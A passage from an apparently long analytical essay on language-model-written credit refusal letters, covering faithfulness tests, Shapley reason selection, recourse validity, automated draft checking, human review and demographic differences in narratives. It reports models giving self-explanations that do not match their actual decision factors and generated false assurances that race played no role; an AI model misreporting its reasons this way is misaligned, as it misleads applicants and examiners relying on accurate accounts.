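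Small models also did poorly when their explanations were compared with SHAP values. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* reports that when Gemma 2 9B classified financial records, the directions it gave for its own factors matched the SHAP values of its decisions about 50% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. Asking for a rationale raised the figure only to 57%. The paper suggests that the model judged factors by how their names sounded. SHAP is also an approximation, so some disagreement is expected, but an accurate account should match it much more often than chance.

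Other researchers ask a language model what change would have reversed its decision, then test the answer by making the change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds that models tend to propose changes so large that they would obviously reverse the decision. A lender's model might, for example, tell the car-loan applicant that she would have passed with no debts at all. When models aimed for small changes, their answers were often misleading about the point at which the decision would change. Asking them to predict their own behaviour first didn't significantly help.

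*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's ability to propose edits that change its own decision depends mainly on scale, with larger models succeeding more often. It also reports that one style of prompt made the explanations look more like human reasoning but less faithful, so tuning prompts by reading the results can mislead.

The most favourable evidence comes from studies of prediction. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) finds that explanations helped people and other language models predict what a model would do on related cases, though the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers built those cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reaches a similar conclusion.

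The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible. Suppose a language model refuses most applicants because of high debts, but refuses some borderline applicants because they live in a minority neighbourhood. If it always gives debt as the reason, people who read its explanations will predict most of its decisions correctly, but the stated reason will be false in every case that the neighbourhood decided. A good average prediction score therefore can't show that a lender's notices are accurate, because the cases that matter most legally may be few.

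### A test for current models

No published study appears to have measured all three tasks on current frontier models with real loan data. A convincing study would use a credit model whose exact reasons anyone can compute, such as an additive model with a fixed baseline, so that the result wouldn't depend on whether SHAP is reliable. It would include several thousand refused applicants, many of them with factors that affected the decision in surprising directions.

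To test rewording, researchers would give each language model the table and the applicant's details and have it write a complete letter. In some tables, they would secretly reverse the direction of one factor. A language model that follows the table would report the reversed direction, while one that relies on common sense about lending would "correct" it. Geng and colleagues suggest a similar stress test with shuffled rankings and decoy factors. The researchers should publish the share of letters with at least one wrong, missing or invented factor, rather than an average, because each applicant receives a whole letter.

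To test inference, the language model would get the same file without the table. Its score should beat both random picks and a rule that always names the lender's four most common reasons. If it can't beat that rule, the test gives no evidence that it inferred anything about the individual applicant.

To test the language model's explanations of its own decisions, researchers would have it decide each application and give its reasons. They would then change the factors it named, one at a time, and see whether the decision changes. They would also have to change factors it didn't name, including the neighbourhood, because testing only the stated reasons can't reveal an unstated one. Two factors may each be enough for a refusal, so the researchers should also change factors in combination. They should repeat every run several times to separate real effects from random variation.

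The sample has to be large. If a study finds no errors in *n* letters, the highest error rate *p* that is still reasonably consistent with that result (at 95% confidence) satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. A perfect score on 100 letters could therefore hide an error rate of 3%, or 300 false letters in every 10,000. Ruling out more than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 letters without a mistake.

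The study should also measure how often the letters that lenders send now misreport a factor, because no one has published an error rate for systems like Earnest's drop-down menu either. If that rate were 5%, a language model that misreported a factor in 1% of letters would be an improvement, though those letters would still be inaccurate.

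## Which reasons must be named, and whether an applicant can act on them

Researchers need a list of correct reasons to grade a letter against. Regulation B requires the reasons to be accurate, but several different lists can accurately describe the same refusal. An applicant can also act on an accurate reason and be refused again.

### Tests of faithfulness that disagree

Shanklin and colleagues show how far tests of faithfulness can diverge, using a made-up model with four inputs that gives one case a score of 20. They compare three explanations of that score. Each explanation assigns an importance to every input, and so has a top two. They apply three published tests:

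- *Infidelity* removes one input at a time and measures how badly the explanation's figures predict the change in the score.
- *Sufficiency* keeps only the top two inputs and measures how far the score falls.
- *Comprehensiveness* removes the top two inputs and measures how far the score falls.

| Top two inputs in the explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
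|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one test. Removing input 1 lowers the score by 12, far more than removing any other input, so the explanation that gives input 1 the right weight best predicts the effect of changing one input. But inputs 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, so they can't account for the result by themselves.

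The tests check different things that a list of reasons could mean, and none of them is faulty. Comprehensiveness roughly corresponds to asking whether a refused applicant would do better if she fixed everything in the letter. Sufficiency is closer to asking whether the named factors would have been enough to get an otherwise ordinary application refused.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests of faithfulness in a common form. The tests differed in which altered cases they looked at, which model responses counted in the explanation's favour, and how they combined the results. They conclude that the word "faithful" does not settle these choices, which have to be justified by the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

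This could let a lender pick whichever test its letters pass, the kind of discretion Bordt and colleagues object to. Asking the lender to justify its choice helps only if it commits to a test before seeing the results.

### Comparing the applicant with someone the bank would approve

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on a method from Wells Fargo, a large US bank that later applied for a patent on it. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. It compares a refused applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve, and divides the difference in their log-odds of default among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons for the refusal.

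The method calculates these shares as SHAP does, by switching inputs to the applicant's values one at a time and averaging over every order, but it starts from one approved profile instead of a population average. With two factors, the share of the first is

E₁ = ½ [f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + ½ [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]

where f is the log-odds, D marks the declined applicant's values and A marks the approved profile's. The bank only has to run its model on mixtures of the two profiles, of which K inputs allow 2ᴷ. Nair and colleagues consider this practical for up to about 20 inputs.

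They demonstrate it on simulated credit card data, with a limit of 25% on the risk of default. One applicant has an estimated risk of 86%. When the inputs are taken separately, the largest shares are for the number of accounts at least 30 days late (31.3%), the total amount past due (28.9%) and the length of the credit history (26.5%). Because the measures of late payment overlap heavily, the researchers then treat them as one factor. Late payment then accounts for 75.7% and the credit history for 30.2%. (The total exceeds 100% because the applicant's balances counted slightly in their favour.) A notice with two reasons would therefore mention the credit history only if the bank had grouped its inputs first.

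*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a bank generally can't get a group's share by adding up the separate shares within it. In this case, the three late-payment shares add up to 4.55 in log-odds, while the grouped share is 4.48. Grouping can also hide what the applicant needs to know. If "revolving credit" counts against her, the cause might be a high balance, heavy use of her credit limit or a low limit, and the group's share doesn't show which one the notice should name.

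### Choosing the reference profile

Nair and colleagues say their method works with any reference profile. They say banks commonly use the best or nearly the best value of every input, but they think a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. Their own demonstration, however, uses a favourable profile with a default risk of 1.6%.

The table shows the effect of using a near-perfect profile as the comparison. It compares the applicant in an invented car-loan case first with the average person who only just passed, and then with a made-up ideal customer.

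| Factor | Applicant | Just passed | Share of log-odds | Ideal customer | Share of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances, % of limit | 85 | 70 | +0.30 | 10 | +1.50 |
| Debt payments, % of income | 45 | 33 | +0.48 | 20 | +1.00 |
| Missed payments in two years | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Years in current job | 10 | 6 | −0.20 | 25 | +0.75 |
| Total | | | +0.83 | | +3.75 |

Her ten years in one job help her when she is compared with people who barely passed, but they become the third-largest reason for refusing her, ahead of the missed payment, when she is compared with the ideal customer. A letter telling her that ten years is too short would lead her to seek more years in the job, which she can't speed up and doesn't need.

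Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval limit. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her. The notice is also meant to show her where she fell short, and she didn't need to be an ideal customer to qualify. One of the two example methods in the official comments uses applicants at or just above the passing score. This is a strong argument. The comments accept other methods only if their results are substantially similar to those of the examples, and a lender that listed her job as a reason would struggle to show that similarity.

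Nair and colleagues also consider comparing each applicant with the nearest approved profile, which would show her the smallest change that would have led to approval. They see two difficulties. The boundary between approval and refusal is uncertain because the bank estimates it from data, and the bank might struggle to explain to many customers why it compared each of them with a different profile. Comparing every applicant with an average of people who just passed avoids the second difficulty, but it no longer shows her the smallest change. Another option is to find the nearest approved profile by changing only factors she can realistically alter.

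### When two factors count only together

Even with a fixed reference, a lender has to decide how to treat factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

If the credit history switches to the applicant's value first, the score doesn't change, and switching her credit use then adds 4. In the opposite order, her credit use adds 0 and her credit history adds 4. Each factor's average contribution is therefore (0 + 4) / 2 = 2.

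| Factor | Shapley share | Improvement if she corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name the late payments and the inquiries, but she would gain most by using less of her credit, which would remove the whole 4. If the credit bureau had recorded her credit use wrongly, nothing in the notice would prompt her to check it.

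Ranking factors by the last column would fix this case but fail in another that the researchers raise. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor gets zero and the notice omits a penalty that may have decided the case. Shapley sharing would give each factor half of the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer no replacement rule, but they ask anyone who ranks reasons by Shapley shares to explain why a fair division of the score should decide which reasons an applicant is told.

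A lender could run both calculations and look for combinations of inputs wherever the results differ widely. Prose has an advantage over a checklist here, because a letter can give "your short credit history together with your heavy use of credit" as a single reason. But a language model can write that only if the bank's calculation has found the pair, and an ordinary SHAP table has one row for each input and none for combinations.

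### FinRegLab's tests on refused applicants

The examples above have a handful of inputs, while lenders' models may have hundreds. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested explanation tools on models of that size in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study for FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research organisation. They used credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and 3,000 applicants whom a model would have refused a credit card because their predicted risk of default was above 10%. Companies that sell such tools named four inputs as the reasons for each refusal, and the researchers did the same with free software.

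The researchers didn't know the true reasons, so they tested the lists in two ways. They looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named inputs. If the model would approve the match, something outside the list must have mattered. They also changed the four inputs, favourably where possible, and checked how many refusals turned into approvals. For the two complex models, an XGBoost model and a neural network, the average results were:

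| How the tool chose four inputs | Matching applicants the model would approve | Refusals reversed by changing the four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest shares that raised the risk | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The best SHAP tools clearly found inputs that mattered, while LIME did little better than chance. With logistic regression the gap was much smaller.

Some SHAP tools ranked inputs by the absolute size of their shares, which can select a factor that helped the applicant. These tools did worse, with up to 24% of matches approved. He and Martens also sort their attribution table by absolute size. That works for describing a prediction in general, but a lender that took its reasons for refusal from the top rows could cite a factor that counted in the applicant's favor.

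Good tools also disagreed with one another. For the complex models, two tools from the best group had an average of only 1.8 of their four inputs in common. For the same refusal by the same model, an applicant could therefore receive two lists from good tools that name mostly different inputs.

The researchers say that most of this disagreement disappears once they group related inputs or allow for correlations, but their figures on grouping only partly support this claim. Sorting the inputs into 14 kinds of information, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, raised the overlap from 1.8 to 2.25 out of four. Sorting them by loan product raised it to 3.1, but that scheme has only four categories, and naming a category as broad as credit cards does not give an applicant a specific reason.

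The companies also tried to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For complex models, the changes they proposed often weren't enough unless they involved many inputs or were impractically large. When a model's decision depends on hundreds of inputs, it may be impossible to reverse it by changing only four.

The 2023 report updates research that FinRegLab published in April 2022, so the tools may have improved since. The companies couldn't see what some inputs meant because the data provider had masked the descriptions. The tests therefore cover choosing inputs but not turning them into reasons that a customer would read.

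### A correct reason that doesn't help

Arunkumar V could measure whether reasons help much more precisely, because the decisions came from written rules instead of a credit model. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Under the US rules, either fact bars the family. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, had the rules and the application in its prompt. It explained that the assets were over the limit and cited the correct regulation, but it did not mention the home. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing authority will refuse it again because of the home.

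The study calls the missing property *recourse validity*. An explanation is recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the person's request stays the same. The request stays fixed because advising a student to apply for a different grant doesn't help her get this one.

A program can check this exactly. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the independent reasons for a refusal, each a minimal set of facts that is enough for a refusal on its own. Let C be the facts the explanation cites, leaving out the request itself. The explanation is recourse-valid when

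C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

It must cite at least one fact from every reason. In the housing case, R₁ is the assets and R₂ is the home, so citing only the assets misses R₂.

One correct reason is enough only if it overlaps with all the others. In six of the seven rule systems, at least 95% of refusals with several reasons had no single reason that was enough. The exception was a set of permissions modelled on the software site GitHub, where all the reasons involved the person's role.

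### Why checks of correctness miss the problem

The 20 language models wrote 141,750 explanations. Another language model extracted the facts each cited, and a program then tested for recourse validity. Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand, and those labels led to the same verdict 95% of the time.

The study used AUC to measure how well different checks picked out the explanations that gave recourse, where 0.5 again means guessing. One check was whether the explanation disclosed a reason that had caused the refusal. It scored 0.93 on the small open models when a refusal had only one reason, but 0.49 across all 20 models when there were several.

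Checking for correctness failed because "your assets are over the limit" and "your assets are over the limit and you own a home" are both correct, but only the second gives the family a way to qualify. Of the explanations that covered at least one reason completely, 37% would have left the person refused. The share of reasons an explanation covered was a much better guide, with an AUC of 0.73.

Language models acting as judges made the same mistake when asked to rate correctness. Three of them rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings had an AUC of only 0.56 to 0.62. When asked instead whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts cited, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. A lender would have needed to compare the judges with the exact calculation to know which one to trust.

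### Results by model and by number of reasons

For refusals with several reasons, the share of explanations that gave recourse varied widely:

- 23% to 70% for the 11 small open models, which have 8 to 21 billion parameters
- 44% to 97% for four open models with 27 to 32 billion
- 92% to 99% for five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol at the top.

The number of independent reasons affected the results as much as the choice of model did. The next table gives average rates. The third column covers the small models when prompted to name every rule that caused the refusal, and the fourth covers four open models that reasoned before answering.

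| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small models told to name every rule | Open models with reasoning | Anthropic and OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The best current models almost always give recourse when a refusal has two or three reasons. Several still often fail when there are four or more, although only 34 cases had that many. At low reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna each gave recourse in 76% of these cases. At high effort, Sonnet did so in 93%, Luna in 88% and Haiku in only 78%.

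The instruction to name every rule is easy to add, and it helped. All 14 open models that had started below 90% improved, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The newest commercial models gained at most 5 points because they had little room to improve. The small models' explanations became longer, citing an average of 4.6 facts instead of 3.3, and for ten of the 11 small models, a smaller share of those facts was relevant.

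Results were better still when the prompt listed every reason that a program had computed, with three of the small models giving recourse 95% of the time on average. This supports Geng and colleagues' view that another method should find the reasons and a language model should put them into words.

### From a correct reason to advice that works

Recourse validity is a generous standard because an explanation meets it if *some* change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation recommends a different one. Arunkumar V therefore also extracted the changes that explanations recommended, applied them exactly and ran the rules again.

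Three small models had to tell applicants what would need to change. More than 80% of their explanations contained a usable recommendation, but following it reversed the refusal only 17% to 21% of the time. By the more generous standard, 25% to 34% of the same explanations gave recourse. Asking the models for advice did not make them better at covering all the reasons.

When 13 models wrote directly to the person, at any length, their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. Recourse validity for the same explanations ranged from 37% to 95%. Only two of the 13 models were commercial, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest systems. A second language model extracted the recommended changes, and nobody checked its output by hand. Still, the gap is large enough that a lender shouldn't send advice without rerunning the decision on the changed application.

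Some applicants can't act on any explanation. When the study held fixed the facts that an applicant can't reasonably change, such as citizenship, 45% of the food assistance refusals with several reasons allowed no route to approval, compared with 70% for student aid and 86% for public housing. These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they are not the shares of real applicants in this position. The study didn't measure whether language models tell such applicants that nothing they do will help.

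### Credit scores and the four-reason guideline

The seven rule systems covered public benefits and access to computer systems, not credit. The error rates don't apply to lending, because in a credit score a strong factor can make up for a weak one and few factors can cause a refusal on their own.

The same failure can still happen. The car-loan applicant has to lower her log-odds by about 0.79 to get under the 20% limit, and a clean payment record would lower them by only 0.50. A letter that named only her missed payment would be true, but improving that factor alone could not get her approved. Many lenders also combine a score with fixed rules. If her score were too low and the bank also refused her under a rule against recent bankruptcies, she would have two independent reasons for refusal, like the family applying for housing.

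The official comments say that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. As Arunkumar V notes, a notice can follow that guidance and still give the applicant no recourse when more than four reasons apply. In the refusals with four or more independent reasons, the applicant would have had to change 4.5 facts on average to succeed.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the guidance sets no maximum and the comments also forbid leaving out a principal reason for a refusal by a scoring system. A lender whose five fixed rules each barred an applicant should name all five. The guidance makes more sense for a score built from hundreds of inputs, where a tenth reason would tell the applicant very little. The lender could then keep the list short and add a statement it has tested, such as "Improving these four factors to the level of our typical approved customer would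 not have been enough." This would keep the applicant from reading the reasons as instructions for getting approved.

Under Regulation B, a notice that accurately names the principal reasons is lawful even if the applicant can do nothing about them. Being able to act on the reasons still matters to the law's educational purpose, and it matters more in Europe, where the CJEU has suggested counterfactual explanations.

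### What evidence from applicants would settle

All these results assume that people follow an explanation exactly. Arunkumar V tested how readers respond, using language models in place of people. The models chose changes that addressed every reason for the refusal in 1% to 4% of trials when given one correct reason, and in 11% to 96%, depending on the model, when given all the reasons. The paper also cites user studies in which ordinary reason codes helped people as often as counterfactual explanations did, but each refusal in those studies had only one reason.

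A lender could find out by randomly assigning refused applicants to three kinds of letter, all of them lawful:

1. The current notice.
2. A notice that names every principal reason and says when they have to be fixed together.
3. The same notice with a realistic change that the lender has tested on its model.

It would follow everyone for at least a year, including people who never reapply, and record how many found errors in their files, how many changed the factors named and how many got a loan. Suppose that 10% of refused applicants normally get a loan within the year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%, at the usual 5% significance level, the lender would need about

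n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

people for each kind of letter. A large lender refuses that many applicants quickly.

The lender should also check whether the people it later approves repay. An applicant might lower her card balances for a month to get approved and then run them up again. The advice would then have changed her score but not her risk. If the tested advice led to no more approvals than the plain list of reasons, lenders would have little reason to accept the extra errors that generated advice can bring.

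## Whether checking and human review can make narratives reliable

A bank can't guarantee that a language model will never reverse a factor, but it can try to catch the error before the letter goes out. Several studies have measured how well automatic checks do this. There is less evidence on human reviewers, and it is less encouraging.

### Checking a draft before release

Most proposals for checked letters follow roughly the same steps:

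1. The bank computes the reasons and stores them in a table with each factor's value, direction and rank.
2. A language model writes a draft from the table.
3. A second language model, which hasn't seen the table, reads the draft and records each claim in a fixed format.
4. An ordinary program compares those claims with the table.
5. If everything matches, the bank releases the letter. If not, the program sends the errors back for a new draft. After a set number of failures, the bank sends a fixed template filled in from the table.

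Suppose a draft lists the car-loan applicant's ten years in one job as a factor that counted against her. The second model records "years in job, 10, raised risk". The table shows that this factor lowered her risk, so the program rejects the draft.

The extraction step builds on *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024), which proposed automated metrics for scoring narratives without surveys. Pratama and Tseng recommend the template in the last step, and their checks for membership, direction and coverage would fit into the fourth step.

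The program would still pass an invented rationale, such as the sentence about a financial cushion, if it names a real factor and gives the right direction. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which a card lists the evidence the text may use and restricts statements such as causal claims. A second model then reviews the draft. A bank could go further and reject any sentence that doesn't match a row in the table.

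### How many errors automatic checks catch

He and Martens tested this approach on their 100 first drafts, about 30 of which contained an error. In the version that worked best, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only a list of which factors were wrong and how. After two revisions, 3 narratives still had errors.

Adding a model that edited for style undid most of this improvement, leaving 25 to 28 faulty narratives. The editing model sometimes suggested regrouping factors to improve the flow, or reversing a factor's direction to fit common sense. A bank should therefore do any stylistic editing before the final check.

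The figure of 3 in 100 may be too low, because the same extraction step guided the revisions and scored the results, so any error it missed would count as a success. He and Martens chose not to look for missed errors, citing an earlier validation that had found none. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked their own extraction model, Grok 4.20, by hand and found that it had read 94 of 100 narratives entirely correctly. An applicant gets a template if a misreading causes a false alarm, but she gets a letter containing an error if the misreading hides a real one.

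In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) measured overlooked errors directly. They had a language model do the whole comparison without a separate program, then labelled the drafts by hand. They used open models with 14 to 30 billion parameters, and none of the five tasks involved lending.

| Model that wrote the drafts | Model that checked them | Faulty drafts caught | Good drafts wrongly rejected |
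|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | Qwen3 30B | 182 of 209 (87%) | 18 of 731 |
| gpt-oss 20B | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 9 of 209 (4%) | 23 of 731 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | gpt-oss 20B | 181 of 234 (77%) | 19 of 486 |
| Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss 20B | 170 of 188 (90%) | 30 of 271 |

These counts come from the paper's table of results. According to the paper's text, the best pair blocked 164 faulty drafts, which doesn't match the table.

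DeepSeek-R1 approved almost everything, so using it as a checker would have given a bank little protection against errors. Qwen3 scored 100% on planted errors but only 82% to 95% on drafts with naturally occurring ones, so tests with planted errors can make a checker look better than it is.

The share of released letters that are still wrong depends on both the writer and the checker. If *e* is the share of faulty drafts, *c* the share of those that the checker catches, and *r* the share of good drafts it wrongly rejects, then

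share wrong after checking = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

For the first pair in the table, this gives 27 / 740, or about 3.6%. With a better writer that makes errors in 6% of drafts, the same checker would leave about 0.8% wrong, or 80 letters in every 10,000. This assumes the better writer's errors are equally easy to spot, but they may well be subtler.

Rewriting an explanation until the checker approves it has a similar weakness. Mermigkis and colleagues sent 65 faulty explanations back for correction, and each pair of models eventually approved at least 63. But the checker makes mistakes, so some of the approved explanations may still be faulty. A bank should limit the number of attempts, because each new draft is another chance for the checker to miss an error. The process took around three minutes per explanation, which is acceptable for a letter that a lender has 30 days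 to send.

A program that compares extracted claims with a table is better for checking credit letters than a language model that gives an overall verdict. The program's comparison is exact, so the main source of error is the extraction, which a bank can test separately.

### Whether people notice a fluent mistake

No published experiment appears to have tested how many loan officers notice false reasons planted in credit letters. The closest studies test whether people catch wrong answers or bad advice from AI.

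Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates to judge answers to hard science and mathematics problems. The participants could follow an explanation but generally could not solve the problem themselves, much like an employee who reads a letter without access to the credit model. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgments. Each group had 25 people. The paper's figures imply these results for three of the five groups.

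| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 54% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 57% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. The figures are too uncertain to support this firmly. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgments, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is roughly

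√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 7 percentage points

The 3-point rise in how often people accepted wrong answers could easily be due to chance, as could the 7-point fall when they saw both sides. But people who saw a one-sided explanation still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so reading it was a poor safeguard.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gives stronger evidence that explanations can do harm. When a language model's answer was wrong and came with an explanation but no sources, participants answered correctly only 17.2% of the time, less often than people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues, summarising related work, note that people relied less on wrong answers when shown sources or inconsistencies. This suggests that a bank could help reviewers by showing the relevant row of the attribution table beside each sentence of the narrative.

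*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the experiment closest to lending. In it, 306 participants judged loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The experiment compared a dashboard of explanations with a chat interface. Participants relied too much on the AI with both, and more so when a language model drove the chat. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

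Text explanations don't always raise trust more than understanding, at least by people's own account. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 128 people saw charts of model behaviour with and without text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. People with the least experience of such charts gained most. But participants rated their own understanding and weren't tested on it, so the result doesn't rule out the same illusion.

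*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that narratives about energy forecasts didn't improve readers' accuracy on any of five tasks and made unreliable forecasts harder to spot. The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the result is weak evidence about how people would do, but it is a reason to run the same tests on them.

More trust isn't always desirable. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that people who better understood charts of biased models trusted those models less. A bank that judges its letters by how much customers trust them could favor letters that hide problems.

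### Making human review work

Loan officers in a field experiment made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to question an AI's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). So review can help if the reviewer is looking for faults. Two other findings suggest this attitude is hard to maintain.

Incentives can weaken human review. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI when explanations showed that it penalised non-white or female borrowers, but they tended to avoid the explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment. A reviewer paid by the number of letters approved would have a similar reason not to look closely.

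Reviewers may also check less carefully as they get used to the explanations. In interviews for *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), a fraud analyst who double-checked explanations expected to work faster after coming to trust them. If only 0.8% of letters are wrong, someone who reads 100 a day will see fewer than one error a day on average and will have a strong incentive to skim.

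A bank can measure how often reviewers catch errors by secretly adding letters with planted errors to their queue and stopping those letters before they go out. Reviewers would have to catch 59 planted errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of such errors, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The planted errors should include plausible ones, such as citing a short credit history when the model never used it.

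Nominal human review could be worse than none. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank, in which customers followed investment advice more closely when a human banker had the final say over the AI's output. Similarly, a refused applicant may be less likely to question a letter signed by an employee, even if the employee only glanced at it.

### Different narratives for different groups

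Checks on individual letters can also miss differences between groups. Van den Bulck and colleagues looked for such differences in letters to people who had received an unfavourable decision about credit, promotion, school or law school. The five language models from their accuracy tests wrote about each case using three versions of the prompt. One stated protected characteristics such as sex, age or race, one left them out, and one changed a single characteristic and kept everything else the same. The predictive models hadn't used these characteristics, so the computed reasons were identical in all three.

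The third version gives the clearest test, because any systematic difference must come from the label. These are some of the significant results.

| Language model and data | Label changed | Effect on the narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, law school | Non-white applicants described as white | Share that commented on protected characteristics fell from 38% to 10% |
| GPT-4.1, school | Girls described as boys | Tone fell from 0.44 to 0.36 |
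| GPT-4o mini, school | Students' health described as bad | Share mentioning health rose from 2% to 44% |
| GPT-4o mini, credit | Older applicants described as 25 | Tone fell from 0.04 to −0.03 |

Tone here is the number of positive words minus the number of negative ones, divided by their total, so it runs from −1 to 1. The word list was developed for product reviews, and a change of 0.07 may be too small for an applicant to notice.

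The comments by Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured applicants that race and gender had played no role. These assurances took up space in letters limited to 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants covered an average of 14.7% of the less important factors when the prompt stated race, compared with 28.0% when it didn't. In nearly half of cases, GPT-4o mini's comments on health falsely claimed that health affected the outcome.

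Leaving protected characteristics out of the prompt removed most of these differences, but not those caused by factual errors. On the credit records, GPT-4o mini tended to name the applicant's current account as the main factor whether or not it was. The current account was the main factor more often for men, so the model named the right main factor for 90% of men and only 65% of women. The only setup with no significant differences combined the two most accurate models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, with prompts that omitted the characteristics. With 100 cases per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences.

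This matters for US refusal notices. Shanklin and colleagues point out that these notices can discourage discrimination only if they give the real reasons. If the credit model relies on a stand-in for race, a generated assurance that race played no role undermines that purpose, because the applicant may then decide not to complain. The language model has only the information in its prompt as a basis for the assurance.

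Examiners may also compare letters across groups to look for unequal treatment. If the language model introduces differences between groups, examiners could see a pattern that isn't in the lender's decisions, or miss one that is. The risk is greater when the language model also makes the decision. In the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, models added reasons for refusal when the neighbourhood was described as mostly minority, most of which the actual lender had not given.

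A lender should therefore keep protected characteristics out of the prompt, use fixed text for the required statement about discrimination, and repeat the label-swapping test on its own letters. The test is easy to run because it needs no real applicants.

### What an examiner would need to see

A bank that can't reconstruct how it produced a letter will struggle to defend it. No US rule lists the records a bank must keep for generated narratives, but such records would let an examiner trace an error to its source.

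| Record | Use to an examiner |
|---|---|
| Applicant's data, model output and attribution table | Checking the letter against the computed reasons |
| Full prompt and settings | Seeing what the language model knew, including anything it should not have received |
| Exact version of each language model, with the date | Finding every letter that a faulty version wrote or checked |
| All drafts, extracted claims and check results | Seeing how often drafts failed and how the bank responded |
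| Letter as sent | Knowing what the applicant read |
| Name of the person responsible | Knowing who can stop the system and must answer for it |

*Pramana* (2026) proposes a standard record of this kind. For each claim, it would store the source, the model that made the claim, the time and the method of verification, so that an examiner could repeat the verification. The paper cites SR 11-7 and a CFPB circular that are no longer in force, but the design doesn't depend on either.

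Running the language model again is a poor substitute for these records. He and Martens turned off the randomness in their models' word choice, but repeated readings of the same narratives still differed slightly. A vendor may also withdraw the model version that wrote a letter. A bank can still make the comparison repeatable by using an ordinary program, which will always give the same result from the stored claims and table.

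When a vendor changes its model, the bank should rerun a fixed set of test cases before using the new version to write to customers. The set should include factors that affected a decision in a surprising direction, since language models tend to report the expected direction instead. Until the results are in, the bank can keep using the old version or send templates.

The responsible person needs the authority to switch to templates without having to persuade the department that bought the system. Naming someone is especially important in the US, where SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and a letter-writing tool could otherwise have no one responsible for it.

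### Why not use the template?

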